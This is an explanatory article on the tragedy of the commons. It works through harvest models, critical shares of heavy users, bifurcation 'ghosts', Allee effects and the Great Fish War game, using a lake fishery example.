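# How a Non-Conserving Minority Can Collapse a Shared Resource

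## Shared resources, conserving and non-conserving users, and what counts as collapse

Many people often share the same fishery, pasture, forest or groundwater basin. Such a resource renews itself at a limited rate, and if its users together take more than it replaces, it shrinks and may disappear. Ecologists and social scientists call this the tragedy of the commons. The best-known accounts describe everyone taking too much, but a few heavy users can sometimes ruin a resource that most people treat with care. Whether they do depends in large part on how much they take, how fast the resource grows back, how much of it there is at the start, and whether the other users can restrain or exclude them.

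Such a resource is called a common-pool resource. In *The Drama of the Commons*, Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues define it as one where each person's use leaves less for others and keeping people out is costly. A radio broadcast is also hard to keep from people, but listeners do not use it up, so economists class it as a public good. The cost of keeping people out can change with technology. Barbed wire, for example, made it practical to close off rangeland that herders had until then entered freely.

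### A lake of fish

Take a lake that twenty boats fish. The stock is the amount of fish in the lake at a given time, and regeneration is the growth of that stock by its own breeding. A nearly empty lake regenerates little because few fish are there to breed. A full one regenerates little because the fish compete for food. Growth peaks somewhere in between, and a common formula for it is

regeneration per year = r × S × (1 − S/K)

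where S is the stock, K is the most the lake can hold, and r is the yearly growth rate of a very small stock. Suppose K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.4. A stock of 500 tonnes then adds 100 tonnes a year, while a stock of 200 or of 800 adds only 64. The maximum sustainable yield, meaning the largest amount that people can take in every period without shrinking the stock over time, is 100 tonnes.

If each boat lands 4 tonnes a year, the fleet takes 80, and the stock settles at about 724 tonnes, where regeneration is also 80. These boats are conserving users, because the resource would last if everyone took as much as they do. Suppose five of the twenty raise their catch to 12 tonnes. If all twenty did this, they would take 240 tonnes, so these five are non-conserving users. (Researchers also call the two types cooperators and defectors, or low and high consumers.) The total catch is now 120 tonnes,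 more than the lake can replace at any stock. The decline looks mild for a long while, and after ten years 468 tonnes remain, nearly two thirds of the original stock. After that, the shrinking stock replaces fewer fish each year while the catch stays the same, and the boats land the last of them in the twenty-third year.

If only two boats had raised their catch to 12 tonnes, the fleet would have taken 96 and the stock would have settled at 600. The critical share is the fraction of non-conserving users above which the resource collapses, and in this lake it lies between two and three boats in twenty. This arithmetic assumes that boats land the same tonnage however scarce the fish become. Real catches usually drop as fish become scarcer, which slows the decline and can halt it.

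Collapse means that the stock falls to zero, or to a level from which it does not recover under continued use. For example, suppose a hard winter leaves the lake with 250 tonnes. At that size, the stock grows by 75 tonnes a year, but the twenty careful boats, still landing 4 tonnes each, take 80. Unless they cut back, they will empty a lake that could have sustained the same catch from a larger starting stock.

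Authors differ on what counts as a "tragedy" of the commons. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, Vahmian and Paarporn (2026) use mathematical models and reserve the word for a resource level that goes to zero. Karpoff (2021) argues in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* that physical exhaustion is only part of the problem, because competing users can waste a fishery's whole value on boats and fuel while plenty of fish remain. That waste is a real loss but not a collapse, and evidence of it does not by itself show that a resource is about to vanish.

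### From Lloyd's pasture to Ostrom's governed commons

Aristotle complained that what is common to the greatest number gets the least care, and Banner's *The Banality of the Commons* finds that the argument was already familiar by the early nineteenth century. Its classic form comes from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who asked in 1833 why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted". EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd* reproduces his answer, which compares a private field with a common. Someone who puts more cattle into a private field that is already full gains nothing, because the new cattle eat what the owner's other animals would have eaten. On a common, the new cattle eat mostly what other people's cattle would have eaten.

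Two American fisheries biologists made a similar point about Alaskan canneries in a 1919 report that Karpoff quotes. They wrote that a canner who left fish to spawn protected nothing, because "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans" whatever he spared. This is close to the problem of a conserving user among non-conserving ones.

The economist H. Scott Gordon modeled this problem in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). He argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation at sea reflects the fact that sea fisheries yield no economic rent, the surplus of a resource's value over the cost of getting it. Anyone may fish, so boats keep arriving until the average boat only covers its costs and the surplus is gone. Each fisher counts the cost of his own effort but ignores how it raises others' costs by thinning the fish. As Dietz and colleagues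 explain, the fleet ends up fishing more than it would to get the maximum sustainable yield. They add that the biology under the model was less certain than its users assumed. Gordon himself noted that large broods of young fish did not seem to depend on large numbers of spawning adults.

Hardin's *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which became one of the most cited scientific articles of the century, borrowed Lloyd's pasture for an essay on human population growth. Hardin described "a pasture open to all", and the most lasting objection was to the words "open to all". Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, replied that common property is not "everybody's property". A group that owns land in common keeps outsiders off it, and often limits its own members too. English villages did this by stinting, which gave each user a quota of animals,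 such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop also argued that overgrazing did not cause the enclosure of the English commons, which they attributed largely to feudal lords wanting the land for commercial wool and to changes in farming.

Scholars now distinguish a common-pool resource from the arrangements for owning and managing it. Under open access, no rules define who may use the resource or how much they may take. The same lake or pasture could instead have a private owner, a government owner, or a community with its own rules. Confusing the resource with these arrangements has caused harm. In the 1960s and 1970s, many governments took over forests, pastures and inshore fisheries. Dietz and colleagues report that this often removed working local rules and put nothing enforceable in their place. The governments could not monitor the boundaries, so the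 resources became open access.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom supplied the evidence that changed the field in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. The lasting ones shared features such as clear limits on who may use the resource, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* adds that the failed cases usually lacked such institutions. The comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the survival, but it does refute the claim that ruin is inevitable. Limits and penalties also let a village act against the neighbour who grazes thirty cows, whereas the users of an open-access pasture can only watch or add more cows themselves.

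### Hardin's herder

Hardin's famous argument about the commons is about incentives. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin sets at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing because everyone on the pasture shares the harm. A rational herder therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 but destroys grazing worth 2, a loss shared equally among the ten. (If the loss were 1, as in Hardin's version, the group would break even.) A herder who adds an animal gains 1 and bears 0.2 of the damage, for a net gain of 0.8. If all ten add one, each gains 1 and bears 2, so each ends up worse off by 1 than if nobody had. But a herder who refrains while the other nine go ahead loses 1.8, so no herder can do better by holding back alone.

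Ten added animals are therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Universal restraint is not an equilibrium, because any single herder could raise their payoff from 0 to 0.8 by adding an animal. This structure is called a prisoners' dilemma, after two suspects who each gain by informing on the other but are both worse off if both inform than if neither does.

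Dietz and colleagues report that experiments support the argument when people choose once and cannot talk, but not necessarily when they meet repeatedly with no fixed end or can communicate. Some theorists also doubt that the payoffs have this shape in a village whose families expect to stay. There, each user may prefer to hold back if the others do, which leaves two equilibria, one in which users conserve the resource and one in which they ruin it. Hardin's conclusion that every herder must add animals "without limit" also goes further than the arithmetic supports. As the grass thins, another animal earns less, and a herder stops adding animals when it no longer pays, just as Gordon's fleet stops growing while there are still fish in the water.

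This story also has no minority, since every herder is the same and every herder overuses. It is harder to reason about a population in which most people hold back, whether from habit, rules, conscience or long-term self-interest, and some do not. Hardin discussed people who hold back mainly to predict that they would disappear. He argued that those who answer an appeal to restraint lose ground to those who ignore it, so over time the appeal selects against conscience. For the same reason, he thought voluntary taxes would favour "the conscienceless".

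### What a minority is a minority of

Someone who says a minority destroyed a fishery may be counting people rather than catch. In the lake, five of the twenty boats are a quarter of the fleet but land 60 of the 120 tonnes, or half the catch. The gap between the two measures can be much larger when a few users have much bigger boats or pumps than the rest.

Heavy users can cause a collapse even when they take a minority of the catch. If three boats land 12 tonnes each and seventeen land 4 tonnes each, the heavy users take 36 of the 104 tonnes, about a third, and the fish still cannot reproduce fast enough to replace what is caught. The seventeen conserving boats each fish moderately, but their combined catch leaves the lake with too little spare capacity to absorb the excess. Whether to blame the three boats or the size of the fleet depends partly on how much each boat was entitled to catch,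 which is not a biological question.

In some models, the users are whole populations, such as countries that fish the same sea under different policies. Paarporn and Nelson (2024), in *Two competing populations with a common environmental resource*, studied one "responsible" population, whose incentives would sustain the resource if it were alone, and one "irresponsible" population that never restrains itself. Vahmian and Paarporn extended the model to one responsible population and any number of greedy ones. In the extended model, the resource collapses when the greedy populations' combined extraction rate, the speed at which they degrade the resource, exceeds the responsible population's restoration rate, the speed at which its restraint can rebuild it, however many greedy populations there are. If the restoration rate is 1, a single greedy population with an extraction rate of 1.2 destroys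 the resource, but the resource can survive four greedy populations at 0.2 each, a total of 0.8, if the responsible population's incentives are strong enough.

### Damage by taking and damage by example

The five boats emptied the lake through their own catch, while the other fifteen fished exactly as before. This is the direct route to collapse, in which the total take exceeds what the stock can replace.

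Heavy users can also do harm by changing how others behave. In a later entry for Econlib, an online library of economics, Hardin explains this by adapting a phrase from James Madison: "A single nonangel in the commons spoils the environment for all". The non-angel first gains an advantage over the angels. Some of the angels then see that they are losing out and give up their restraint to get a share while they still can.

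Hardin's sentence is false in general if it is read as a claim about the direct route. One boat taking 12 tonnes brings the lake's total catch to 88, and the stock drops from 724 tonnes to about 673 and stays there. But if two neighbours notice the full hold and do the same, the fleet takes 104 tonnes and the lake will be empty in about sixty years. The first boat's extra catch would not have emptied the lake alone, and the lasting harm comes from others copying it. How readily people do so is an empirical question. Many are conditional cooperators, who conserve as long as they expect enough others to do so. In his entry, Hardin describes how the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose members share their goods, keep this process in check. He reports that in colonies of fewer than about 150 people, shame keeps members from taking too much and working too little, but that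 it becomes less effective in larger ones.

The make-up of a microbial population can change without any individual changing its behavior. *Tragedy of the Commons in the Chemostat* (2017) is a mathematical study of cells growing in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrient and outflow of culture. Some of the cells are cooperators that produce a shared good, and others are cheaters that live off it. Cooperators persist on their own, but if cheaters appear, "even in extremely low numbers", the whole population eventually dies out, cheaters included. The cheaters are a tiny minority only at the start. Cells that put no resources into the shared good grow faster than cells that do, and the good runs short as its producers dwindle.

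The others' reaction can also help the resource. In Paarporn and Nelson's model, conserving becomes more rewarding relative to heavy use as the resource gets scarcer, so when the irresponsible population takes more, a larger fraction of the responsible population conserves. This offsets part of the damage until the whole responsible population is conserving. Beyond that point, any further extraction brings the resource down.

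## Harvest models with fixed behaviour: how many heavy users a stock can bear

The simplest way to find out how many heavy users a stock can bear is to hold everyone's behaviour fixed. Nobody in these models learns, copies a neighbour or gives up and goes home, so the outcome is a matter of arithmetic. Most of them start from the growth formula that gave the lake its yield of 100 tonnes. With R for the stock, as most modelling papers write it,

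growth per year = rR(1 − R/K)

Ecologists call this logistic growth. Because growth per tonne of fish, r(1 − R/K), falls steadily as the lake fills, total growth peaks at half of K, where it equals rK/4. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, takes its benchmarks from this decades-old formula.

The modeller then has to decide how the catch depends on the stock. Two common and seemingly reasonable assumptions give quite different answers.

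### Catches that rise and fall with the stock

Suppose each boat catches a fixed fraction, e, of the fish in the lake each year, called its effort. A boat with an effort of 0.01 lands 5 tonnes a year from a stock of 500 tonnes and 1 tonne from a stock of 100. The assumption makes sense if boats search at random and every fish is equally easy to catch.

Let there be N users, a share m of them with a high effort eH and the rest with a low effort eL. Together they remove a fraction N[(1 − m)eL + m·eH] of the stock each year. A very small stock grows by a fraction r. If the fleet removes less than that, the stock survives, and if it removes as much or more, the stock dwindles to nothing. Setting the two fractions equal and solving for m gives the critical share:

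m* = (r/N − eL) / (eH − eL)

The term r/N is the break-even effort, the level that would be just enough to ruin the stock if every user adopted it. The numerator is how far each conserving user's effort falls below that level, and the denominator is how much more a heavy user takes than a conserving one.

With r = 0.4 and twenty boats, the break-even effort is 0.02 per boat. If conserving boats have an effort of 0.01 and heavy ones 0.05, the critical share is 0.01/0.04, or 25%, so five heavy boats are enough to collapse the lake's stock. With no heavy boats, the stock settles at 500 tonnes and yields its maximum of 100 tonnes a year. Each boat that switches to heavy effort lowers the long-run stock by another 100 tonnes. Once four have switched, each heavy boat puts in five times its original effort to land the same 5 tonnes a year as before anyone switched.

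The fifth heavy boat drives the stock towards zero, but slowly, because the catch shrinks as the stock does. The stock falls from 500 tonnes to 100 after twenty years, and about 24 tonnes remain after a century.

The critical share depends strongly on how much each heavy user takes. If all the other boats conserved, a single boat with an effort of 0.21 would do as much damage as five boats at 0.05. Extra restraint by the conserving boats helps only modestly. If they halve their effort to 0.005, the lake can carry six heavy boats instead of four. Doubling the growth rate to 0.8 raises the critical share to 75%. Published models can produce equally high figures by assuming that heavy users are only mildly greedy. *Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources* (2023) includes a case in which conserving users take 0.7 times the break-even level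 and non-conserving users take 1.1 times, which also gives a critical share of 75% if nobody changes behaviour.

The formula can also give a share below zero or above one. *Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource* (2022) distinguishes three cases by comparing the growth rate with the low and high harvest rates. If growth is slower than both, the stock collapses even when everyone harvests at the low rate. If growth is faster than both, no mix of users can destroy the stock, although it never reaches its full size. If growth is between the two, the outcome depends on the mix of users.

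The starting stock does not appear in the formula. If the fleet's total effort is E, the stock changes each year by R(r − E − rR/K). This is still logistic growth, but with a lower growth rate, r − E, and a lower ceiling, K(1 − E/r). *Modelling co-evolution of resource feedback and social network dynamics in human-environmental systems* (2024) rewrites its resource equation in the same way, and the sign of the new growth rate determines whether the resource survives or collapses. Even a tiny remaining stock grows back if the rate is positive, and even a full lake empties if it is negative. The same rule holds for a population that grows in yearly steps, as in Math Insight's *Harvest of natural populations*.

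A stock that starts low does take longer to recover. A remnant of 10 tonnes needs about twenty years to reach half its lasting level with no heavy boats, and about fifty-five years with four.

### The same catch every year

Now return to the boats that land a fixed 4 or 12 tonnes a year. This could describe a quota, a contract or a family that needs so many fish a year. If H is the total catch, growth equals catch at two stock levels:

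R = (K/2) × (1 ± √(1 − 4H/rK))

The upper level is stable. If a bad year pushes the stock a little below it, growth exceeds the catch and the stock recovers. If the stock falls a little below the lower level, it grows by less than the boats take, so it shrinks and then grows even less. A stock that starts above the lower level therefore rises or falls to the upper level, while one that starts below it dies out. Modellers call this bistability, meaning that the same rates can lead to two lasting outcomes, depending on the starting stock.

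| Heavy boats out of 20 | Proportional catch: lasting stock (tonnes) | Fixed catch: yearly total (tonnes) | Fixed catch: lasting stock (tonnes) | Fixed catch: must start above (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 80 | 724 | 276 |
| 1 | 400 | 88 | 673 | 327 |
| 2 | 300 | 96 | 600 | 400 |
| 3 | 200 | 104 | none | no safe start |
| 4 | 100 | 112 | none | no safe start |
| 5 | 0 | 120 | none | no safe start |

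The fleet with fixed catches eventually wipes out the stock, although it looks more careful at first because it takes 80 tonnes a year, while the other fleet takes 100. It also leaves more fish in the water until the stock is gone.

The formula for the critical share is the same as before, except that the maximum sustainable yield per boat replaces the break-even effort. That yield is 5 tonnes, so the critical share is (5 − 4)/(12 − 4), or 12.5%. In a fleet of twenty, two heavy boats (10%) are below this share and three (15%) are above it.

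But the lake can bear at most 12.5% heavy boats, and only if it starts with at least 500 tonnes. A lake that starts at 350 tonnes grows by 91 a year, which leaves room for one heavy boat. At 300 tonnes it grows by 84, so a single heavy boat, which brings the total catch to 88, will empty it. Below 276, as after the hard winter, even twenty conserving boats are too many. The fraction of heavy users a fishery like this can tolerate therefore depends on its current stock.

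*Biomass*, a textbook chapter on harvesting, gives "two recipes for extinction": take more than the maximum sustainable yield, or take less than that from a stock that is already too small. A manager might instead set the catch at exactly the maximum sustainable yield, expecting the stock to stay at its most productive level forever. In *Mathematics and Resource Management*, the mathematician Colin Clark (2013) points out that this fails if the stock starts below that level, which is common among sea fish.

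Hunting studies favour proportional takes for much the same reason. *Modelling parameter uncertainty reveals bushmeat yields versus survival trade-offs in heavily-hunted duiker* compared the two rules for duikers, small African antelopes. Proportional hunting gave local populations a better chance of survival for the same average yield, because hunters took fewer animals in poor years and from slow-growing populations. But the proportional rate with the highest yield still drove some populations extinct.

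### Why the decline looks slow before it is fast

As heavy boats join the fixed-catch fleet, the upper level falls and the lower level rises. The gap between them is 447 tonnes with no heavy boats, 346 with one and 200 with two. At a catch of 100 tonnes the two levels meet at 500, and at any larger catch neither exists, because the stock grows by less than the catch at every size. Mathematicians call this merging and vanishing a saddle-node bifurcation. XYZ Homework's *Differential Equations*, an open textbook, says that systems near such a point "look healthy right up until they do not". With two heavy boats, the catch is still steady, but the distance to the dividing line is less than half what it was with none.

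With a third heavy boat, the yearly catch is only 4 tonnes above the most the lake can replace. Starting from 724 tonnes, the stock loses 24 in the first year and reaches 600 after about nine years. Around 500 it loses only 4 tonnes a year, and it takes almost forty years to fall from 600 to 400. Then the losses grow again, and the last 400 tonnes are gone in about fifteen years.

The stock declines slowly around 500 tonnes because its growth there nearly equals the catch. Mathematicians call this lingering effect of the vanished equilibrium the "ghost" of the bifurcation. The delay grows with the inverse square root of the distance past the critical point, a law that Kuehn (2008), in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*, describes as well known. Canela, Alsedà and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification*, traced the same law in a simple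 ecological model. A smaller excess therefore produces a longer and more misleading plateau. If the three heavy boats took 11 tonnes each instead of 12, the total catch would be 101 tonnes, one tonne over the limit, and the stock would last about 140 years.

It is hard to tell from the early years whether a stock will level off. After nine years, a lake with two heavy boats holds about 645 tonnes and one with three holds about 600, and the decline is slowing in both. The stock with two heavy boats will level off at 600 tonnes, but the other will keep falling.

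The plateau leaves about 57 years in which it would be enough for the three heavy boats to go back to 4 tonnes each. After that, the stock is below 276 tonnes and the whole fleet has to cut back. By the time the stock reaches 200 tonnes, it grows by only 64 tonnes a year, and banning the three boats would not stop the decline because the seventeen conserving boats land 68. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), reviewing ecosystems from lakes to deserts, describe the same general pattern, in which gradual change has little effect until a threshold and the shift that follows is hard to reverse. They add that field observations provide only suggestive evidence of such alternative states, and that a good diagnosis also needs experiments and models.

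### Between the two rules

Real catches probably lie somewhere between fixed and proportional. Clark and Mangel (1979), in *Aggregation and Fishery Dynamics*, explained why for tuna in the eastern tropical Pacific. Purse seiners, boats that circle a school with a net, catch tuna that gather near the surface around porpoises or floating debris. Clark and Mangel compared two assumptions about school size. If it is proportional to the whole tuna population, crews notice scarcity early because their nets come up lighter. If schools refill to about the same size whatever the population, crews keep making full hauls from a shrinking stock.

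In Clark and Mangel's first simulation, which used their best guesses for the numbers, the fishery collapsed when effort rose to 18,000 vessel days a year. The tuna population had been declining gradually, but neither the total catch nor the catch per day of fishing dropped much until the fishery was almost gone. Clark and Mangel therefore warned that a steady catch per boat does not prove that the stock is steady. They did not claim that real tuna stocks were declining this way, noting that tuna had not collapsed as anchoveta and herring had, and they said they were not qualified to judge which assumption about schools was right.

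*Collapse and recovery times in non-linear harvesting with demographic stochasticity* (2019) uses a formula for a catch that levels off when fish are plentiful. For the lake, let the fleet's yearly catch be C × R/(R + 100), where R is the stock in tonnes and C is what the boats would land if fish were unlimited. With 100 tonnes in the water they land half of C, and with 900 tonnes they land 90% of it. At high stocks this is close to a fixed catch. Three heavy boats, with C at 104, no longer ruin the lake, which settles at 656 tonnes if it starts above 244. The lake can carry five heavy boats, at a lasting stock of 500 tonnes, if it starts above 400, but a sixth empties it.

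So a modest drop in catches when fish get scarce doubles the number of boats it takes to cause a collapse, from three to six. Estimating a critical share for a real fishery therefore requires knowing how catches respond to scarcity, and few fisheries have good data on catches at very low stocks. The dependence on the starting stock is more robust, because it occurs for every fleet whose catch levels off in this way, as long as the boats take a larger fraction of a small stock than the stock can replace.

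### The Allee effect

All these examples assume that fish breed fastest per head when they are few. Some populations instead grow more slowly per head when they are few, because fish may struggle to find mates or predators may go on eating the same number from a smaller stock. Ecologists call this the Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who studied it in the 1930s, and fisheries scientists call it depensation. In the strong form, a population that falls below some threshold shrinks until it dies out, even if nobody fishes it.

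*The role of the Allee effect in common-pool resource and its sustainability* (2024) adds a strong Allee effect to a model of low and high extractors by writing growth as rR(R/A − 1)(1 − R/K), where A is the threshold. Suppose A is 200 tonnes and the boats catch in proportion to the stock, with efforts of 0.01 and 0.05 as before. This lake is much more productive than the old one when well stocked, with growth of up to 210 tonnes a year, yet it can support one fewer heavy boat. The lasting stock is 845 tonnes with no heavy boats, 800 with one, 741 with two and 600 with three. With four, there is no lasting stock. Under plain logistic growth, each heavy boat lowered the stock by the same amount, so the fishers had warning of the collapse.

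The starting stock now matters even though the catch is proportional to the stock. To avoid collapse, the lake must start above 355 tonnes with no heavy boats and above 459 tonnes with two. A depleted stock may also fail to recover after fishing stops. With 150 tonnes and no fishing, the logistic lake adds about 51 tonnes in the next year, while the lake with the Allee effect loses about 13 and keeps declining.

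Researchers dispute how often real fish stocks behave like this, but most of the evidence suggests that it is uncommon. In *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance and prospects for rebuilding*, Hilborn, Hively and colleagues (2014) studied 113 stocks that had at some point fallen below 20% of their recorded maximum. They tested whether a model with depensation fitted the numbers of young fish better than one without. It did for four stocks, and at the usual level of statistical significance for only two, fewer than chance alone would produce. When stocks were very low and fishing was light, they grew 82% of the time. Hilborn and colleagues acknowledge that stocks fished to commercial extinction may never have entered the database, and that few stocks in it had fallen to around 1% of their unfished size, where the effect would matter most.

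Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, fitted four models to records of one cod stock south of Newfoundland from 1959 to 2017. The two that allow an Allee effect fitted much better than the other two once the data included years with few spawning fish. They put the threshold at roughly 45% of the largest spawning stock on record, though tighter limits on the model's parameters lowered it by more than a quarter. Below this threshold, each lost spawner reduces breeding success by more, but growth can still be positive. Falling below it therefore implies a slow and uncertain recovery, but does not by itself imply that the stock is doomed.

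Keith, Bowlby and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts*, studied 77 stocks and found that for most of them population growth rises as abundance falls. Two Canadian cod stocks were exceptions. At 40% of its recorded maximum, the Newfoundland stock would have shrunk by about 11% a year even without fishing. It was growing again at its lowest point, but this result is partly an artefact of the method, since a stock cannot shrink from its own recorded minimum. In simulations without fishing, 62 of the 77 stocks were very likely to double within twenty years.

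A strong Allee effect is therefore probably the wrong default for most fished species, and a low starting stock is dangerous mainly because of how people fish. This is little reassurance to the manager of a particular stock, because the effect shows up only in data from the low stock sizes that the manager is trying to avoid.

### What fixed behaviour leaves out

The most obvious omission is the cost of fishing, which in Gordon's model stops the fleet before the fish are gone. Clark gives the stock at which fishing breaks even as c/(pq), where c is the cost of a unit of effort, p the price of fish and q the ease of catching them. If that stock is 150 tonnes, the five heavy boats with proportional catches never empty the lake, because some of them quit as the stock nears 150. Cheaper fuel, better sonar or a higher fish price weakens this protection by lowering the break-even stock.

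In the *Biomass* model, fishing effort rises when fishing is profitable and falls when it is not. If effort adjusts slowly, the stock declines smoothly to the break-even level, but if it adjusts quickly, the fleet overshoots, loses money and lays people off while the fish recover. Very quick adjustment makes these swings extreme. In a stock with an Allee effect, such a swing could push the population below the level from which it can recover, a risk that calculations based on the average level of fishing would miss.

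The break-even argument assumes a fixed price, but buyers may pay much more for the last few fish. *Fishing and Extinction*, a textbook section, works through a case in which demand responds weakly to price. The outcome again depends on the starting stock, because below a certain level the high price draws enough fishing to make extinction inevitable.

The other users may also react. If they copy the boats that earn more, the share of heavy users changes along with the stock instead of staying at a value the modeller picks.

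## Game theory of harvesting: how rational users respond to one who will not wait

Suppose each fisher plans ahead instead of following a fixed habit, knows how fast the fish breed, and expects the other fishers to plan as well. Such a fisher has a reason to leave fish in the water, because they will multiply. The reason is weaker if someone else will catch them first.

Economists usually study this problem with a model that Levhari and Mirman developed in *The Great Fish War* (1980) with international disputes over fishing rights in mind. Their model has two countries, and later economists extended it to any number of users.

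### The fish war

Measure the stock so that an unfished sea settles at 1. Each season the users catch what they choose, and the rest grows according to the rule

next season's stock = (what is left)^a

where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5 and the users leave 0.25, next season starts with 0.5. A smaller a means faster regrowth.

A user's satisfaction from a season is the logarithm of the catch, so a 10% bigger catch adds the same satisfaction whether the catch is small or large, and catching nothing is infinitely bad. Users also discount the future. A user with a discount factor b of 0.96 counts each season at 96% of the one before, while a user with b = 0.2 counts it at only 20%.

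Levhari and Mirman looked for a Nash equilibrium in which each user's plan depends only on the current stock, not on what the others did before. To find it, we can assume that everyone takes a fixed fraction of the stock each season and look at one user whose catch is c when the amount left is L.

1. Landing slightly more adds satisfaction at a rate of 1/c per unit of fish, which is the slope of the logarithm.
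2. If 1% more is left, next season's stock is a% larger. This user's catch is then a% larger too, and so is the amount left for the season after, when the catch is a²% larger, and so on.
3. Discounting these gains and adding them up gives ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …, which equals ab/(1 − ab). An extra unit left in the water is therefore worth ab/(1 − ab) divided by L.
4. At the best plan the two values are equal, so c = L × (1 − ab)/(ab).

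Every user therefore takes a fixed multiple of whatever is left at the end of the season, which fits the assumption that everyone takes a fixed fraction. The stock equals the amount left plus all the catches, so if user i has discount factor bᵢ, the fraction left each season is

s = 1 / (1 + Σ (1 − abᵢ)/(abᵢ))

where Σ means adding up over all users. Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025), in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, derive the same rule in a more general setting. In the long run the stock settles at s^(a/(1 − a)), which is simply s when a is 0.5.

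Users who plan jointly consider how much a larger stock is worth to all of them. If they are equally patient, the group takes only what a single owner would, and the sum has one term however many users there are. The table applies these formulas to five users with a = 0.5, and "patient" means b = 0.96.

| Users | Long-run stock | Catch per season, each patient user | Catch per season, impatient user |
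|---|---|---|---|
| Five patient, acting jointly | 0.48 | 0.050 | none |
| Five patient, acting separately | 0.156 | 0.026 | none |
| Four patient separately, one with b = 0.2 | 0.070 | 0.0053 | 0.044 |
| Four patient separately, one with b = 0.02 | 0.0096 | 0.0001 | 0.0091 |
| Four patient jointly, one with b = 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.0022 | 0.073 |

If the five users act jointly, they keep the stock close to 0.5, the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield of 0.25 a season. If they act separately, they are just as patient but catch about half as much, from a stock a third as large.

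### Why patience does not save the stock

Patient users take less when one user is impatient. When all five are patient, each takes 17% of the stock per season. If one has b = 0.2, each of the other four takes under 8%, and if b is 0.02, about 1%. The stock still falls, because a user with b = 0.2 takes nine tenths of whatever the other four leave.

Even if the four patient users stopped fishing, an impatient user with b = 0.2 would leave only a × b = 10% of the stock each season, and the stock would settle at 0.10, compared with 0.070 when the four also fish. With b = 0.02, it would settle at 0.01 instead of 0.0096. However little the patient users catch, they cannot keep the stock above the level it would reach if the least patient user fished alone.

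In the last row of the table, the four patient users agree to fish as one. The stock rises from 0.070 to 0.090, but each of them ends up catching less than half as much as before, while the impatient user's long-run catch rises by two thirds. Joosten (2011) reached a similar result in a related game where users choose how harmful their fishing methods are: when users differ enough in patience, the less patient one exploits the more patient one.

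The model has no critical share of impatient users at which the stock collapses. The first impatient user does the most damage, and each additional one adds less. If all five users had b = 0.2, the stock would settle at 0.022, and the first alone causes about 64% of that drop. In the harvest models with fixed behaviour, a few heavy users could go unnoticed until one more made the stock collapse.

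### Agreements among some of the users

Kwon (2006), in *Partial International Coordination in the Great Fish War*, asked which agreements would last among equally patient countries if each was free to leave. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Outsiders do well because each one catches as much as all the members combined.

In the example with five patient users, each lands 0.050 a season in the long run under a pact of all five. If one leaves and the other four stay together, the leaver lands 0.108, while each remaining member lands 0.027, barely more than with no pact. Kwon proved that no pact of more than two countries is stable, however many countries fish. Even a pact of two is stable only if a × b is high, that is, if countries are patient and the stock grows slowly. According to Alderborn and Marín-Solano's account of Kwon's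 results, the minimum is about 0.70 with three countries and 0.93 with eight. In the example, a × b is 0.48, so not even two of the five would stay together.

Breton and Keoula (2014), in *A great fish war model with asymmetric players*, gave the countries two different levels of patience and found that stable pacts still had at most two members. Real fishing agreements often have more, and economists call this mismatch the puzzle of small coalitions.

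The answer may depend partly on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. In Kwon's model, countries assume that the remaining members will carry on as before. *Farsightedness in a coalitional Great Fish War* (2010) drops this assumption, so a country thinking of leaving also considers who might leave next. Much larger pacts can then hold together, because each member fears that the whole agreement will unravel if it leaves.

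Alderborn and Marín-Solano found that, surprisingly, large pacts can also be stable if users have a bias towards the present, an extra discount that applies equally to every future season. With a and b both 0.95, a pact of all five users is stable if this bias cuts the value of the future by slightly more than half, and a pact of twenty is stable if it cuts it by roughly 88 to 95%. They explain this partly by the fact that biased users fish so hard on their own that a new member gains a lot when the others cut back in response. The fish can benefit too. By their formulas, five users who halve the value of the future but keep to a pact leave about 82% of the stock each season, while five unbiased users fishing separately leave 65%.

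The members of each of these pacts share the same bias. Bataille and Zou (2024), in *International Fisheries Agreements*, modeled a patient and a less patient country that jointly manage a stock and split the gains in fixed proportions. The agreement always breaks down in finite time, whatever the proportions, unless the two are equally patient. A larger share makes the patient country stay longer and the less patient country leave sooner. The patient country still leaves once the stock has recovered enough to be worth competing for. Bataille and Zou had in mind cases like Norway's 2002 exit from a herring agreement, after the stock had recovered and the quotas set when it was low no longer suited Norway.

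One remedy is to recalculate the shares as the stock changes, so that each country always gets at least what it could get by leaving the agreement. This usually gives the patient country more, since it would do better than the other if they competed. The remedy works only if countries can trade quotas or pay each other, which the original fish war model does not allow.

### When extinction is an equilibrium

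In the fish war, no amount of impatience drives the stock to zero, for two reasons. Satisfaction is logarithmic, so landing nothing next season is infinitely bad, and no user takes everything. The growth rule also lets a small stock recover very quickly, which is arguably the less realistic of the two assumptions. With the most impatient user in the table, less than 1% of the stock is left each season, and it grows 104-fold by the next, whereas the lake in the earlier examples grows by at most 40% a year.

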